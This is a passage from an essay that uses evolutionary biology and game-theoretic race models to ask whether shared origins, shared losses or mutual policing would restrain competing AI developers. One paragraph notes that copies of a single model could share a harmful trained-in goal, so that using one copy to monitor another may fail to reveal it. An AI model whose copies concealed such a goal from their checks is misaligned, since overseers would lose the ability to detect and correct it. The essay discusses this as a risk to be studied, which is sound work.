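| Develop as a worker or as a queen | Nieces and nephews (0.25 or 0.375) with her own offspring (0.5) | The larva and the adults of the colony |
| Give up the ability to replace the queen, or keep it | Siblings (0.5) with her own offspring (0.5) | The would-be successor, the queen, who would get grandoffspring instead of offspring, and the other workers, who would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings |

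The dispute is mainly about the third decision. A worker can replace the queen only if she can mate with an outsider and stay in the nest. In a 2022 book, Boomsma argues that permanent castes arose only in closed groups, where workers could not do both. Bourke replies that nobody has firmly established that claim, and that worker bumblebees and some worker wasps still have the organ that stores sperm. He takes this as a sign that workers lost their reproductive abilities in stages, as conditions made each loss worthwhile. He also warns that the species alive today are a biased sample, because conflict may have destroyed others.

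Both sides accept that the cells of the first bodies had no conflict of interest. They were sister cells that failed to separate, not independent competitors that later accepted a common authority. This rules out the best-known example for comparison with AI developers, so Rönn's comparison of a global authority with a body fails.

Bodies control cancer, but cancer arises from cells that started out sharing the body's interests and later turned harmful. A closer counterpart among developers would be a company's control over its own departments. Bourke's examples of earlier conflicts are a better model for rival companies. Before bodies could evolve, genomes had to suppress genes that copy themselves at the expense of others, and fair meiosis had to limit cheating between chromosomes.

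Unrelated units have sometimes become parts of a larger individual, as when one microbe engulfed another and the two became the ancestor of all complex cells. Biologists call this an egalitarian transition, as opposed to a fraternal one, in which the parts are relatives. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that kept two competing types together without giving them any shared interest at the start. The experimenters put red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. After 35 rounds the mixtures had survived. When the experimenters chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria took over. Selection from outside kept the two types together without a common origin, but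 it required dozens of groups and the repeated destruction of half of them. No government could use this method on AI developers, because there is only one group of them.

### What do developers have in common?

Founders and staff are the most obvious link between developers. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. OpenAI also competes for customers with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff. Former colleagues may trust one another more easily, which could help in negotiating an agreement, but their income and influence now depend on different companies.

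Developers also share research methods and training data. Most frontier models build on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and are trained on much of the same web text. This makes the models more alike. It probably also increases competition between the companies, since customers can switch more easily between similar products and the companies need the same chips and specialists.

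Open weights come closer to a founding cell. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, passes on behaviour without the file. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek combined the two methods by training open models from Meta and Alibaba on the outputs of its own model, R1. The resulting models had a clear common ancestry, but this gave DeepSeek no share in Meta's or Alibaba's success. The same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models in breach of its terms of use. In that case, one model's possible descent from another caused a dispute between their developers.

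Common ancestry among models also spreads faults. In biology, a harmful mutation in a founding cell ruins only the body that grows from it. A fault in a popular open model can reach many companies' products, and the market may not remove it if those products still sell. Such a model is worth testing before release because a single test can reveal a fault that hundreds of later versions would inherit. Those versions would still need their own tests, since further training can remove safeguards.

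### Why similar companies still compete

Relatedness aligns interests because evolutionary success means leaving copies of genes, and a copy counts equally in any body. A company's success means its own revenue, market share and influence. Suppose a developer loses $2 billion by delaying a model, and a rival earns $3 billion more as a result. The equivalent exchange would be worthwhile for clonal cells, but the developer is $2 billion worse off, however similar the two companies' code may be. If it owned part of the rival, it would recover some of the loss, whatever the companies' origins.

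Even kinship in the biological sense does not prevent relatives from fighting when they are each other's main competitors. Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, give the example of honeybee queens, which may be sisters but fight to the death because a colony has room for only one. To explain the fight, they measure relatedness against the competitors actually present:

r = (recipient's frequency − average frequency) / (actor's frequency − average frequency)

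Each frequency is the share of gene copies that are of the given type. Suppose one queen carries a rare gene on one of her two chromosomes, so her frequency is 0.5. Her half-sister has a one-in-four chance of carrying it too, so her expected frequency is 0.125. The average of the two is 0.3125, so r = (0.125 − 0.3125) / (0.5 − 0.3125) = −1. If the two queens are the only competitors for a single place, one that helps the other reduces her own chance of getting it.

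Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, show that selection for self-sacrifice depends heavily on where the recipient competes. In their example, an animal has a 0.8 probability of sharing a particular gene by descent with each of its neighbours, including the relative it could help. If the relative stays nearby, its gain comes at the expense of equally close kin, and selection favours no sacrifice at all. If the relative moves away to compete with strangers, selection favours helping even when the helper loses nearly four times what the relative gains. The cells of a body are like the second case, because the eggs or sperm they support produce offspring that compete mainly with the offspring of other bodies. Frontier developers are like the first, because their main competitors are the companies they most resemble.

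A defender of the second inference could reply that Hamilton's rule does not require family ties. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule's general form also covers cases in which r is above zero for other reasons. Cautious developers could therefore count as related if their caution mainly benefited other cautious developers. Suppose that five of ten developers are cautious. If the caution of one of these five benefits the other nine developers equally, four of the nine beneficiaries are cautious, so r is (0.44 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about −0.11. If only cautious developers benefit, r is 1.

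A club that shared computing power or safety research only with cautious members could have this effect, and caution might then spread as other companies copied successful members. But the effect would come from the admission rule, which companies with no common history could also adopt. Someone would also have to check that members were cautious, since a careless company would gain by pretending to be.

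Copies of a single AI model resemble the cells of a body more closely than companies do. They all start from one file, so they have no inherited differences and may cooperate easily. But copies can agree with each other without agreeing with people. If training has left a harmful goal in the file, every copy has it, and using one copy to check another may not reveal it. Some cancers pose a similar danger. Howe and colleagues mention tumours that spread from animal to animal among dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. The cells of such a tumour share a common ancestor, but this does not align them with the animal they live in.

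Common origin gives a regulator no reason to expect restraint from AI companies, because nothing that developers share makes one company's gain count as another's. Biology does not show that alliances between these companies will fail, either. Boomsma and Gawne argue that groups formed by "coming together" could never have made a fraternal transition. In nature, such groups fail because selection favours cheats among parts that differ genetically. Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, so the poor record of cells that gather from different places is not evidence that agreements between developers will fail.

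## Can unrelated rivals police one another?

The third inference is that rivals can police one another. Unrelated companies can sign contracts, but someone then has to spend money and effort finding breaches and acting on them. Frank's mathematical model showed that policing can spread among unrelated members of a group, and more easily than among close relatives. This is encouraging because developers, unlike the sister worker bees that destroy each other's eggs, are not kin, and one might expect each to leave the work to the others until nobody does it.

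### Frank's model

The model describes many groups, each sharing a resource such as a pasture. Members differ in two traits. Competitiveness is the effort a member puts into taking more than its neighbours, and policing is the effort it puts into preventing anyone in the group from doing so. A member's fitness, or expected number of offspring, is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

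| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Fitness of one member |
| a | That member's investment in policing |
| ā | Average investment in policing in its group |
| z | That member's competitiveness |
| z̄ | Average competitiveness in its group |
| c | Cost of each unit of policing |
| d | Cost of each unit of competitiveness |

The first factor is the strength a member has left after both traits have used some of it. The second is its share of the resource. Policing protects a fraction ā, which the members divide equally, and each member gets a share of the rest in proportion to its competitiveness. The third factor is the output of the whole group, which falls as unpoliced competition rises, much as it did among the greedy microbes.

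Suppose that competing carries no direct penalty (d = 0) and nobody polices. A more competitive member takes a larger share but shrinks the total. The two effects balance when competitiveness equals 1 − r, where r is a member's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. Every member then has a fitness of r. Among n unrelated members, r is 1/n rather than 0, because each member makes up 1/n of the group. Five unrelated rivals therefore have a competitiveness of 0.8 and destroy 80% of what they could have produced.

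If one of the five now invests 0.1 in policing, and each unit of policing reduces its strength by 0.6, it loses 6% of its strength. The group's average policing rises to 0.02, which raises output by 8%, from 0.2 to 0.216. The member's fitness is now 0.94 × 0.216 = 0.203, slightly more than the 0.2 it had before. In a group of two, the same investment raises output by only 5%, from 0.5 to 0.525, which does not make up for the 6% loss.

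In general, policing can spread from zero when

r < 1 − c

Policing can therefore start at any cost below 0.8 with five unrelated rivals, but only below 0.5 with two. Frank (1996) explains why in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*. When relatedness is low, competition ruins most of the group's output, so a little policing brings a large improvement relative to what remains. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so a member that polices them bears the cost for little improvement.

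### Expulsion, strong members and evasion

Policing in this model pays at once, because output rises as soon as competition falls. Punishing a cheat often brings no immediate benefit. For such cases, Frank built a second model with two periods, in which cooperative members can expel selfish ones after the first. Those who do the expelling bear a cost and gain later from living in a more cooperative group. Expulsion can spread from zero when

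c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

where d is now the cost of cooperating and K is the importance of the second period relative to the first. Suppose that five unrelated members each give up half their fitness by cooperating (d = 0.5) and that both periods count equally (K = 1). Expulsion can then start at any cost below 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the second period counts twice as much, the limit rises to 1.2. If there is no second period, K is zero and expelling anyone is a waste.

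AI developers cannot expel a rival from the market, though they could exclude it from an industry body or stop sharing security information with it. A joint refusal to deal with a competitor can break competition law. A company that expects the race to be decided within a few years also has little reason to work now for a better-behaved industry later.

Frank also considered groups in which some members are stronger, meaning they have more resources. At equilibrium, each member invests the group's average in policing, plus the member's extra resources divided by c. Suppose c is 0.1, the average investment in policing is 0.75, and half the members have 7.5% more resources than average while the other half have 7.5% less. The stronger members invest 0.75 + 0.075/0.1 = 1.5, and the weaker ones invest nothing. The stronger members end up no better off than the weaker ones, because they spend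 their whole advantage on policing.

Observations of animals fit this result. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, most animals that punish others are dominant members of their group, because they gain most from the others' cooperation. Fear of retaliation may also matter. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that mothers sharing a nest did not punish partners who nursed too little, and suggests that punishment evolves more easily where a clear hierarchy protects the punisher.

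The richest AI developers could most easily afford to test rivals' models and investigate complaints. In Frank's model, policing always makes the division of resources fairer, but a leading developer could enforce rules that favor itself, such as requiring tests that smaller companies cannot pay for.

Members may also respond to policing by trying harder to get around it. Frank found that once policing can start, selection increases it until it suppresses almost all competition. But if competitive effort has no direct cost, that effort also rises, towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]. For five unrelated members and a policing cost of 0.1, this comes to 4.4, more than five times the 0.8 they would reach without policing. If policing then suddenly stopped, the group would collapse. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at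 the surface.

The outcome is different when competing uses a lot of a member's resources. Strong policing then wastes most competitive effort, so members compete less. Social insects seem to fit this case. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (*Enforced altruism in insect societies*) compared social wasps and the honeybee and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species that destroy workers' eggs more effectively. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that effective policing can explain why so few workers try to reproduce.

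Evading a rule probably costs AI developers little compared with the revenue from a leading model. They can lobby against the rule or design a model to fall just below a legal threshold. A rule that only blocks the gains from careless development may therefore lead to more evasion, unless attempts to evade it also carry a penalty.

### Why worker bees police

Worker bees are the best-known example of mutual policing, but Frank explains their behaviour with a separate model that depends on kinship. A male gets all his genes from his mother, so Frank sets a worker's relatedness to her own sons at 1. On this scale, her relatedness is 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2n) to other workers' sons, where n is now the number of males the queen has mated with.

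| Queen's mates | Relatedness to queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Does selection favour destroying workers' eggs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither way |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

Honeybee queens mate many times, so a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and she gains when the queen's sons replace theirs. She would gain even more by laying eggs herself, so she still has a reason to try. Unrelated developers don't have this kinship reason to police one another. A developer that stops one rival from making a sale gains nothing if another rival makes it instead.

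Relatedness may explain less about insects than the table suggests. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that differences in relatedness did not predict what share of males were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness alone would predict that they let each other reproduce. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced fewer than a tenth of the males. In one hornet species, the queen mates only once, which makes workers more closely related to each other's sons than to hers, but they police each other anyway.

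Hammond and Keller conclude that efficiency must be an important reason for policing, since workers that lay eggs and fight over rank spend less time foraging and caring for the brood. Their sample was large enough to reveal a strong effect of relatedness, though it could have missed a weak one. The efficiency explanation looks more promising for companies, because it depends on harm to the whole group. But a worker benefits from a productive colony mainly because the colony raises her relatives, so even this kind of policing relies on kinship. Developers would need some other stake in their industry's success.

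### A cost that does not shrink

The first factor in Frank's equation means that a member that polices gives up a fraction of what it would otherwise receive. In a group that has destroyed most of its output, this fraction is worth very little, so members give up the least by policing where there is most to police. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, dropped the assumption that the loss is proportional to what a member receives, and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

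A small change to Frank's equation illustrates why. Suppose a member's policing lowers its fitness by a fixed amount, ca. A small investment a raises the member's fitness by a × r(1 − r) through higher output, so policing can start only if c is below r(1 − r).

| Unrelated members | Highest cost at which policing can start, if the cost shrinks with output | Highest cost, if the cost is fixed |
|---|---|---|
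| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When policing has a fixed cost, larger group size becomes a disadvantage, because each of the many unrelated members receives too little of the improvement to justify the expense. A fixed cost is the more realistic assumption for companies, because auditors and lawyers do not become cheaper when an industry is doing badly. Frank's result that low relatedness favours policing therefore gives little reason to expect developers to start policing each other unprompted.

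El Mouden and her co-authors changed other assumptions too. If policing cannot repair all the damage that selfishness does to a group, selection never favours complete policing. Larger groups and competition among relatives both make policing harder to evolve. They also found that groups keep up policing more readily than they begin it. If the same holds for companies, a government might need to set up mutual checks that developers would not have created but would be willing to continue.

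### Evidence from other species and from Switzerland

Unrelated organisms do restrain each other in nature, despite the difficulties in theory. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reviews examples at every level of life, from genes to partnerships between species. It defines enforcement as an action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. An individual can reduce such behaviour by dealing less with selfish partners or by changing how its partners behave.

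Fig trees depend on wasps that pollinate them and lay eggs in their fruit. A tree can abort fruit in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating, and fig species that do this most readily have wasps that pollinate more often. The bobtail squid picks up its light-producing bacteria anew in each generation, so they inherit no shared interest with their host. Yet the squid eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour among them. A piece of DNA called the P element copies itself at the expense of the fruit flies that carry it, and American populations of one fruit fly species took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it.

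Ågren and colleagues also modeled a series of particular biological cases. Enforcement evolved in every model under a wide range of conditions, although a large loss of fitness from enforcing could prevent it or make it less effective. They think enforcement probably matters most where the parties are unrelated. They acknowledge that their survey covers only systems in which someone has looked for enforcement, and that critics have argued that Frank's model makes policing evolve too easily.

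The review gives good reason to think that restraint can exist without kinship, but weaker reason to expect it among equal competitors. A fig tree can destroy a wasp's offspring, and a squid controls the organ in which its bacteria live. Such differences in power make enforcement easier, according to the review. A chipmaker that refuses to supply a reckless developer, as in Rönn's proposed reputation market, would have similar power over that developer, but two developers of similar size would not have it over each other.

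The genome comes closer to policing among equals. When a gene biases meiosis in its own favor, it often carries harmful genes along with it, which harms the rest of the genome. Egbert Leigh compared the genes to a parliament that prevents a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest. But all these genes depend on the survival of the same body. Ågren and colleagues observe that this shared dependence does not prevent conflict, but does give all the genes something to protect.

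The most direct test of the theory in humans comes from Switzerland, where 26 cantons share a federal criminal code but run separate police forces. In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) compared the cantons' police spending and registered crimes per resident. Kümmerli's stand-in for relatedness was an index of similarity that is high in cantons with few inhabitants and a small share of foreigners.

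| Prediction | Correlation found |
|---|---|
| Less crime where residents are more similar, at a given level of police spending | −0.81 (2009) |
| Less police spending where residents are more similar | −0.54 (2009) |
| Less crime where police spending is higher | +0.70 (2009) |
| A fall in crime where police spending rises | −0.44 (changes from 2005 to 2007) |

The positive figure contradicts the prediction, but Kümmerli attributes it to high-crime cantons spending more on police. Comparing changes over time partly avoids this problem. Crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that increased spending and rose in the 6 that reduced it.

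The index is a doubtful measure of relatedness. In 2009, Geneva registered 141 crimes per 1,000 residents, while rural Appenzell Innerrhoden registered 27. In 2008, Geneva spent about 790 francs per resident on police and Appenzell Innerrhoden spent about 240. Geneva is larger and has more foreign residents, but it is also a city, whose commuters and visitors can commit or suffer crimes without counting as residents. Kümmerli warns that correlations cannot establish causes and recommends experiments that vary similarity directly. Even if the pattern is causal, it concerns tax-funded public police, so it is evidence for policing by an agent of the group, not by rivals.

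### Rivals or a specialised enforcer?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, use an economic model to compare cooperation with and without an enforcer. Members of a group repeatedly decide how much to contribute, at a loss to themselves, to something that benefits the others. Without an enforcer, the most effective threat is that everyone will stop contributing for good if anyone does. With one, a member gives up producing to take on the role. The enforcer gives anyone who fails to contribute a single severe punishment, and then everyone returns to cooperating.

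An enforcer loses something by punishing, so it needs a reason to do it. The other members supply one by threatening to end all cooperation if the enforcer lets a violation pass. Suppose everyone values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. A producer will then contribute at most 90% of the benefit it gets from others each year, because it has to contribute every year. The enforcer gives something up only once, when it punishes, but would lose the benefits of all future years if it didn't. It is therefore willing to give up as much as 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 years' worth of benefits for a single punishment.

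An enforcer increases cooperation if the members are patient enough, the group is large enough or punishment is effective enough. A small, impatient group with weak punishments does better without one. Frontier developers are few and a race makes them impatient, which weakens the case for an enforcer. But a government can impose large fines or ban a product, and those punishments may be effective enough to justify an enforcer even in a small group.

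In the model, it can backfire if developers also withdraw cooperation from an offender, because the enforcer acts to preserve future cooperation and then has less to preserve. Relying on the enforcer alone is better when punishment is strong, but a mixture works best when it is weak. *The Interaction of Communities, Religion, Governments, and Corruption* (Jackson and Xing, 2018) gives more support for combining the two. It finds that countries tend to be richer where people can rely on others in their community, especially if the rule of law is also strong. This suggests that informal and formal enforcement can support each other, although richer countries may also find it easier to build both.

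Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the enforcer benefits from cooperation. A government that wants safe AI meets this condition, but one that mainly wants its own companies to win may not. Their model also gives a regulator a reason to enforce rules consistently, since developers that see a competitor break a rule without being punished have less reason to follow it.

Experiments with people give another reason not to let competitors police one another. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) reviews games in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In one such game, players who contributed nothing to the group punished others as much as contributors did. Many players seem to punish in order to catch up with or overtake someone, and their targets often retaliate. In several experiments, punishment did not make cheats more cooperative once researchers accounted for how cooperative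 the other players were.

Much of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums, and Raihani and Bshary note that people outside the laboratory are often reluctant to punish at all. Companies differ from students, but they have an even clearer motive to harm their competitors. If one developer accuses another of unsafe practices, the public cannot easily tell whether the accuser is protecting people or its own sales. Raihani and Bshary suggest that institutions could make punishment more effective by preventing punishers from gaining relative to those they punish. An independent inspector paid the same whichever developer wins would meet this condition.

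### Conditions that developers may not meet

In Frank's models, a member that polices others recovers part of what it gives up because it shares in the group's output. Developers do not pool their revenue, though they may share a reputation or the risk that one company's accident will bring strict laws for all. Whether this gives them enough shared interest to police one another is a separate question. Even if they share little, a developer benefits from stopping a careless direct competitor, but that is ordinary competition, and the developer could have the same reason to stop a careful one.

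The models also rely on competition between groups. In the example of five rivals, the member that policed gained 1.5%, but each of the other four gained 8% without contributing, so the policing member fell behind them. Policing could spread only because groups with a policing member did better than groups without one. Frontier developers form a single group, so natural selection among them would eliminate the one that policed.

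Companies can still choose to police one another, because they can value a gain in profit even when their competitors gain more. A developer that cared only about its own revenue would accept the 1.5% gain. A developer that thought the leading company would take most of the market would refuse it, because it would lose more by falling behind than it would gain. Mutual policing is therefore least likely when developers are racing for most of the market, which is when it would be most useful as a restraint.

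Membership is fixed in Frank's first model, and in his second it changes only through expulsion. New AI companies can start at any time, and they benefit from earlier policing without having contributed to it. Existing ones might also move to escape the rules, and a developer that can leave is harder to punish.

Finally, developers can promise to police if the others do the same, which members in the models cannot do because nothing there is planned. Five companies could agree to pay equal shares of an inspector's salary, so that none of them benefits without contributing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that people often punish free-riders together, and only when the cooperation this sustains is worth the effort. Such coordination makes policing much easier to start. It can also serve bad ends, because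 punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including an agreement to keep prices high or hide accidents.

### What remains of the third and fourth inferences

The third inference holds only in a weak form. Developers' lack of kinship does not prevent them from policing each other, but neither Frank's model nor the example of bees shows that they will. They would need a shared loss to avoid, a cheap way to detect violations, and an agreement beforehand on who pays for the policing. Where these are missing, the evidence better supports an enforcer that does not compete with the companies it polices and can impose serious penalties.

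The fourth inference, that cutting what a developer can gain over its rivals reduces harmful competition, is stronger. If policing is complete (ā = 1), the second factor in Frank's equation equals 1 for every member, however competitive it is. Extra competitiveness then brings no extra share, whether or not the members are related. The calculation also does not depend on who does the policing. Frank describes animals that suppress competition among the microbes living inside them, for instance by randomising which microbes pass to new hosts. Such control may not benefit the host immediately, so it evolves only if groups of hosts and microbes compete strongly with one another. A government can adopt a rule without such competition, because it can act for benefits it expects later.

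For example, if a developer can release a model three months earlier by skipping safety tests, a regulator could require every developer to complete its tests before release, so that skipping them would save no time. The rule would work among companies with nothing in common, provided that the regulator could detect faked results and that faking them cost more than it earned.

However, suppressing all competition between developers would be a mistake. In Frank's model, members live on the group's output, so a member gains when the group produces more. For AI companies, the corresponding quantity is the industry's profit, which can rise while customers and bystanders lose. Developers that no longer competed at all might charge more and still neglect safety. A rule based on the fourth inference should therefore remove the advantage of particular dangerous practices, such as skipping tests,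 and leave companies free to compete on price and quality.

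## Do AI developers stand or fall together?

Companies have a reason to police one another only if they have something in common to protect. The parts of a body do, because they share a common fate. They gain only when the whole body gains, and they lose when it loses. The second inference, that merged interests will restrain AI developers, therefore depends on what the developers share.

### Shared losses and shared gains

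Common fate combines shared losses, meaning that whatever harms the whole also harms each part, with shared gains, meaning that a part can do better only if the whole does. A liver cell has both. It dies when the body dies, and outgrowing its neighbours brings it no lasting advantage, because only eggs and sperm carry genes into the next generation.

Shared losses alone may not prevent cheating. Every chromosome in an animal's body dies with it, yet some still cheat through meiotic drive. Suppose a driving chromosome enters 90% of the gametes instead of 50%. While it is rare, it can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring, on which all the chromosomes depend, by up to 44% (1 − 0.5/0.9). Fair meiosis prevents this by giving both chromosomes in a pair an equal chance of entering each gamete, which removes the gain from cheating.

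Developers resemble chromosomes without fair meiosis. A catastrophe, a public backlash or an industry-wide law would hurt all of them, but each keeps the revenue and influence it wins from the others. Suppose there are five developers, and any one of them can gain 10 by racing, taken equally from its four rivals. Racing also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each developer would lose 500. That is an expected loss of 5 for every developer, including the racer.

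| | Result of racing | Result of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| No rival races | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 |
| All four rivals race | 10 − 10 − 25 = −25 | −10 − 20 = −30 |

Racing leaves a developer 5 better off in either case, so all five race. Their gains then cancel out while the risks add up to 5%, and each ends up 25 worse off than if nobody had raced.

A racer bears its own expected loss of 5, but not the 20 its rivals lose or any harm outside the industry. Racing would become unprofitable if the disaster cost each developer more than 1,000, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. An accident that bankrupts a company worth 500 costs its shareholders 500 whether or not it also kills a million people, although the people running the company may care very much about the deaths.

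Shared gains would make restraint much easier. If the five developers pooled their revenue, the racer's gain of 10 and its rivals' losses would cancel out, leaving only the added risk. Even a small shared loss would then be enough to deter it from racing.

### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, which is how much each team minds another winning. A team without enmity would value a rival's safe success as much as its own, as if they shared the gains.

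The Anh Han and colleagues have developed a series of models in which only the developer that causes a disaster loses from it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses one of them. Two developers race for a prize, and each can follow safety precautions or ignore them and work faster. Suppose ignoring them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If earnings along the way are negligible, each developer can expect the following share of the prize in the time a careful developer needs to finish.

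| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless developer | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |

A developer does better by being careless whether its rival is careful or careless, yet two careless developers do worse than two careful ones. At this speed advantage, carelessness tends to spread against the developers' common interest when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, both do better by being fast, and above it, caution spreads on its own. Making both developers bear the loss would not help, because the careless one would lose no more than before and its careful rival would now lose too.

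Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that, in these models, fining all careless development also suppresses fast development where the risk is low enough to be worth taking.

Recent experiments have put people into similar races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also add to a risk of losing everything, but only the player who is ahead faces that risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's previous moves and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave similarly, the prospect of a shared loss will least deter those that are behind, since they also have less to lose.

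Theorists disagree about whether a large enough shared loss would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the loss makes no difference. If a developer believes that a rival will release a dangerous system anyway, it expects the same disaster whether or not it races, so only the prize affects its decision. In the example of the five developers, the loss did affect the decision, because each racer added to the risk.

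Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for two firms that can watch and respond to each other. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed of development. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike, at a rate called the hazard. Each firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard that racing creates. The figures below assume g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

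| Hazard from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 | Both race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both race, or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α = 1 | Keeping pace is stable and constant racing is not |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that the firms get if both race. When the hazard is smaller, they prefer racing to mutual restraint. The upper limit is the extra growth that a firm gets from its own racing. When the hazard is larger, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, a firm holds back because it expects that racing would lead its rival to race too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on a similar effect when it disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing may not be in a developer's own interest because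 it makes opponents more likely to race.

Shared losses can therefore be enough, but only under demanding conditions. The hazard has to be high compared with the profits from speed, and the firms have to believe that it is. One firm's restraint also has to reduce the risk noticeably, which is easier with two firms than with five. And each firm must soon find out what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms keep new models internal for some time, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and his co-authors found instead that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. Teams in that model choose their level of safety only once, so they can use the information to decide how much safety to give up, but not to respond to a rival's later moves.

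Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of private gains from that of shared losses. In this model, three developers pass through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety research more time. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by more than

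N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A rule that set one pace for all three in their joint interest would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.25%.

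| | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | – | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 | 6% |

When the chance of catastrophe in a race is 75%, removing the private gain from speed lowers the risk more than making each developer count the full loss. When the chance is 25%, counting the full loss does more, closing 80% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 69% for removing the private gain. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half of their computing on research, and that choice largely determines how important the contest appears. The figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts, but they show that when three developers share the loss equally,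 each has far too little reason to slow down.

### Two industries with a shared reputation

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the loss spread to other US nuclear power companies. The public reaction kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reviewed safety in several industries in 2011. The utilities responded within months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its directors told the federal regulator, the NRC, that the industry had equated safety with regulatory compliance. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

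INPO visits plants, monitors their operating data and passes on what works best. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair says that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's own. Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

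Under the Price–Anderson Act, the operators must also all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, believes this arrangement prompted the utilities to found INPO. But in 1979 the law capped each reactor's contribution at $5 million per accident, so fear of the public and the regulator probably mattered more.

Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, and cites a 1998 study in which MIT researchers credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because every utility joined, which left no group for comparison, and because the NRC was inspecting the same plants. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

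INPO also worked under conditions that AI developers lack. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC could punish members that ignored INPO. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that spent more on safety had little reason to fear losing its customers to a careless one. It could even save money by avoiding emergency shutdowns, since a simple one now costs about $10 million. The utilities therefore shared their losses and had little to gain at one another's expense.

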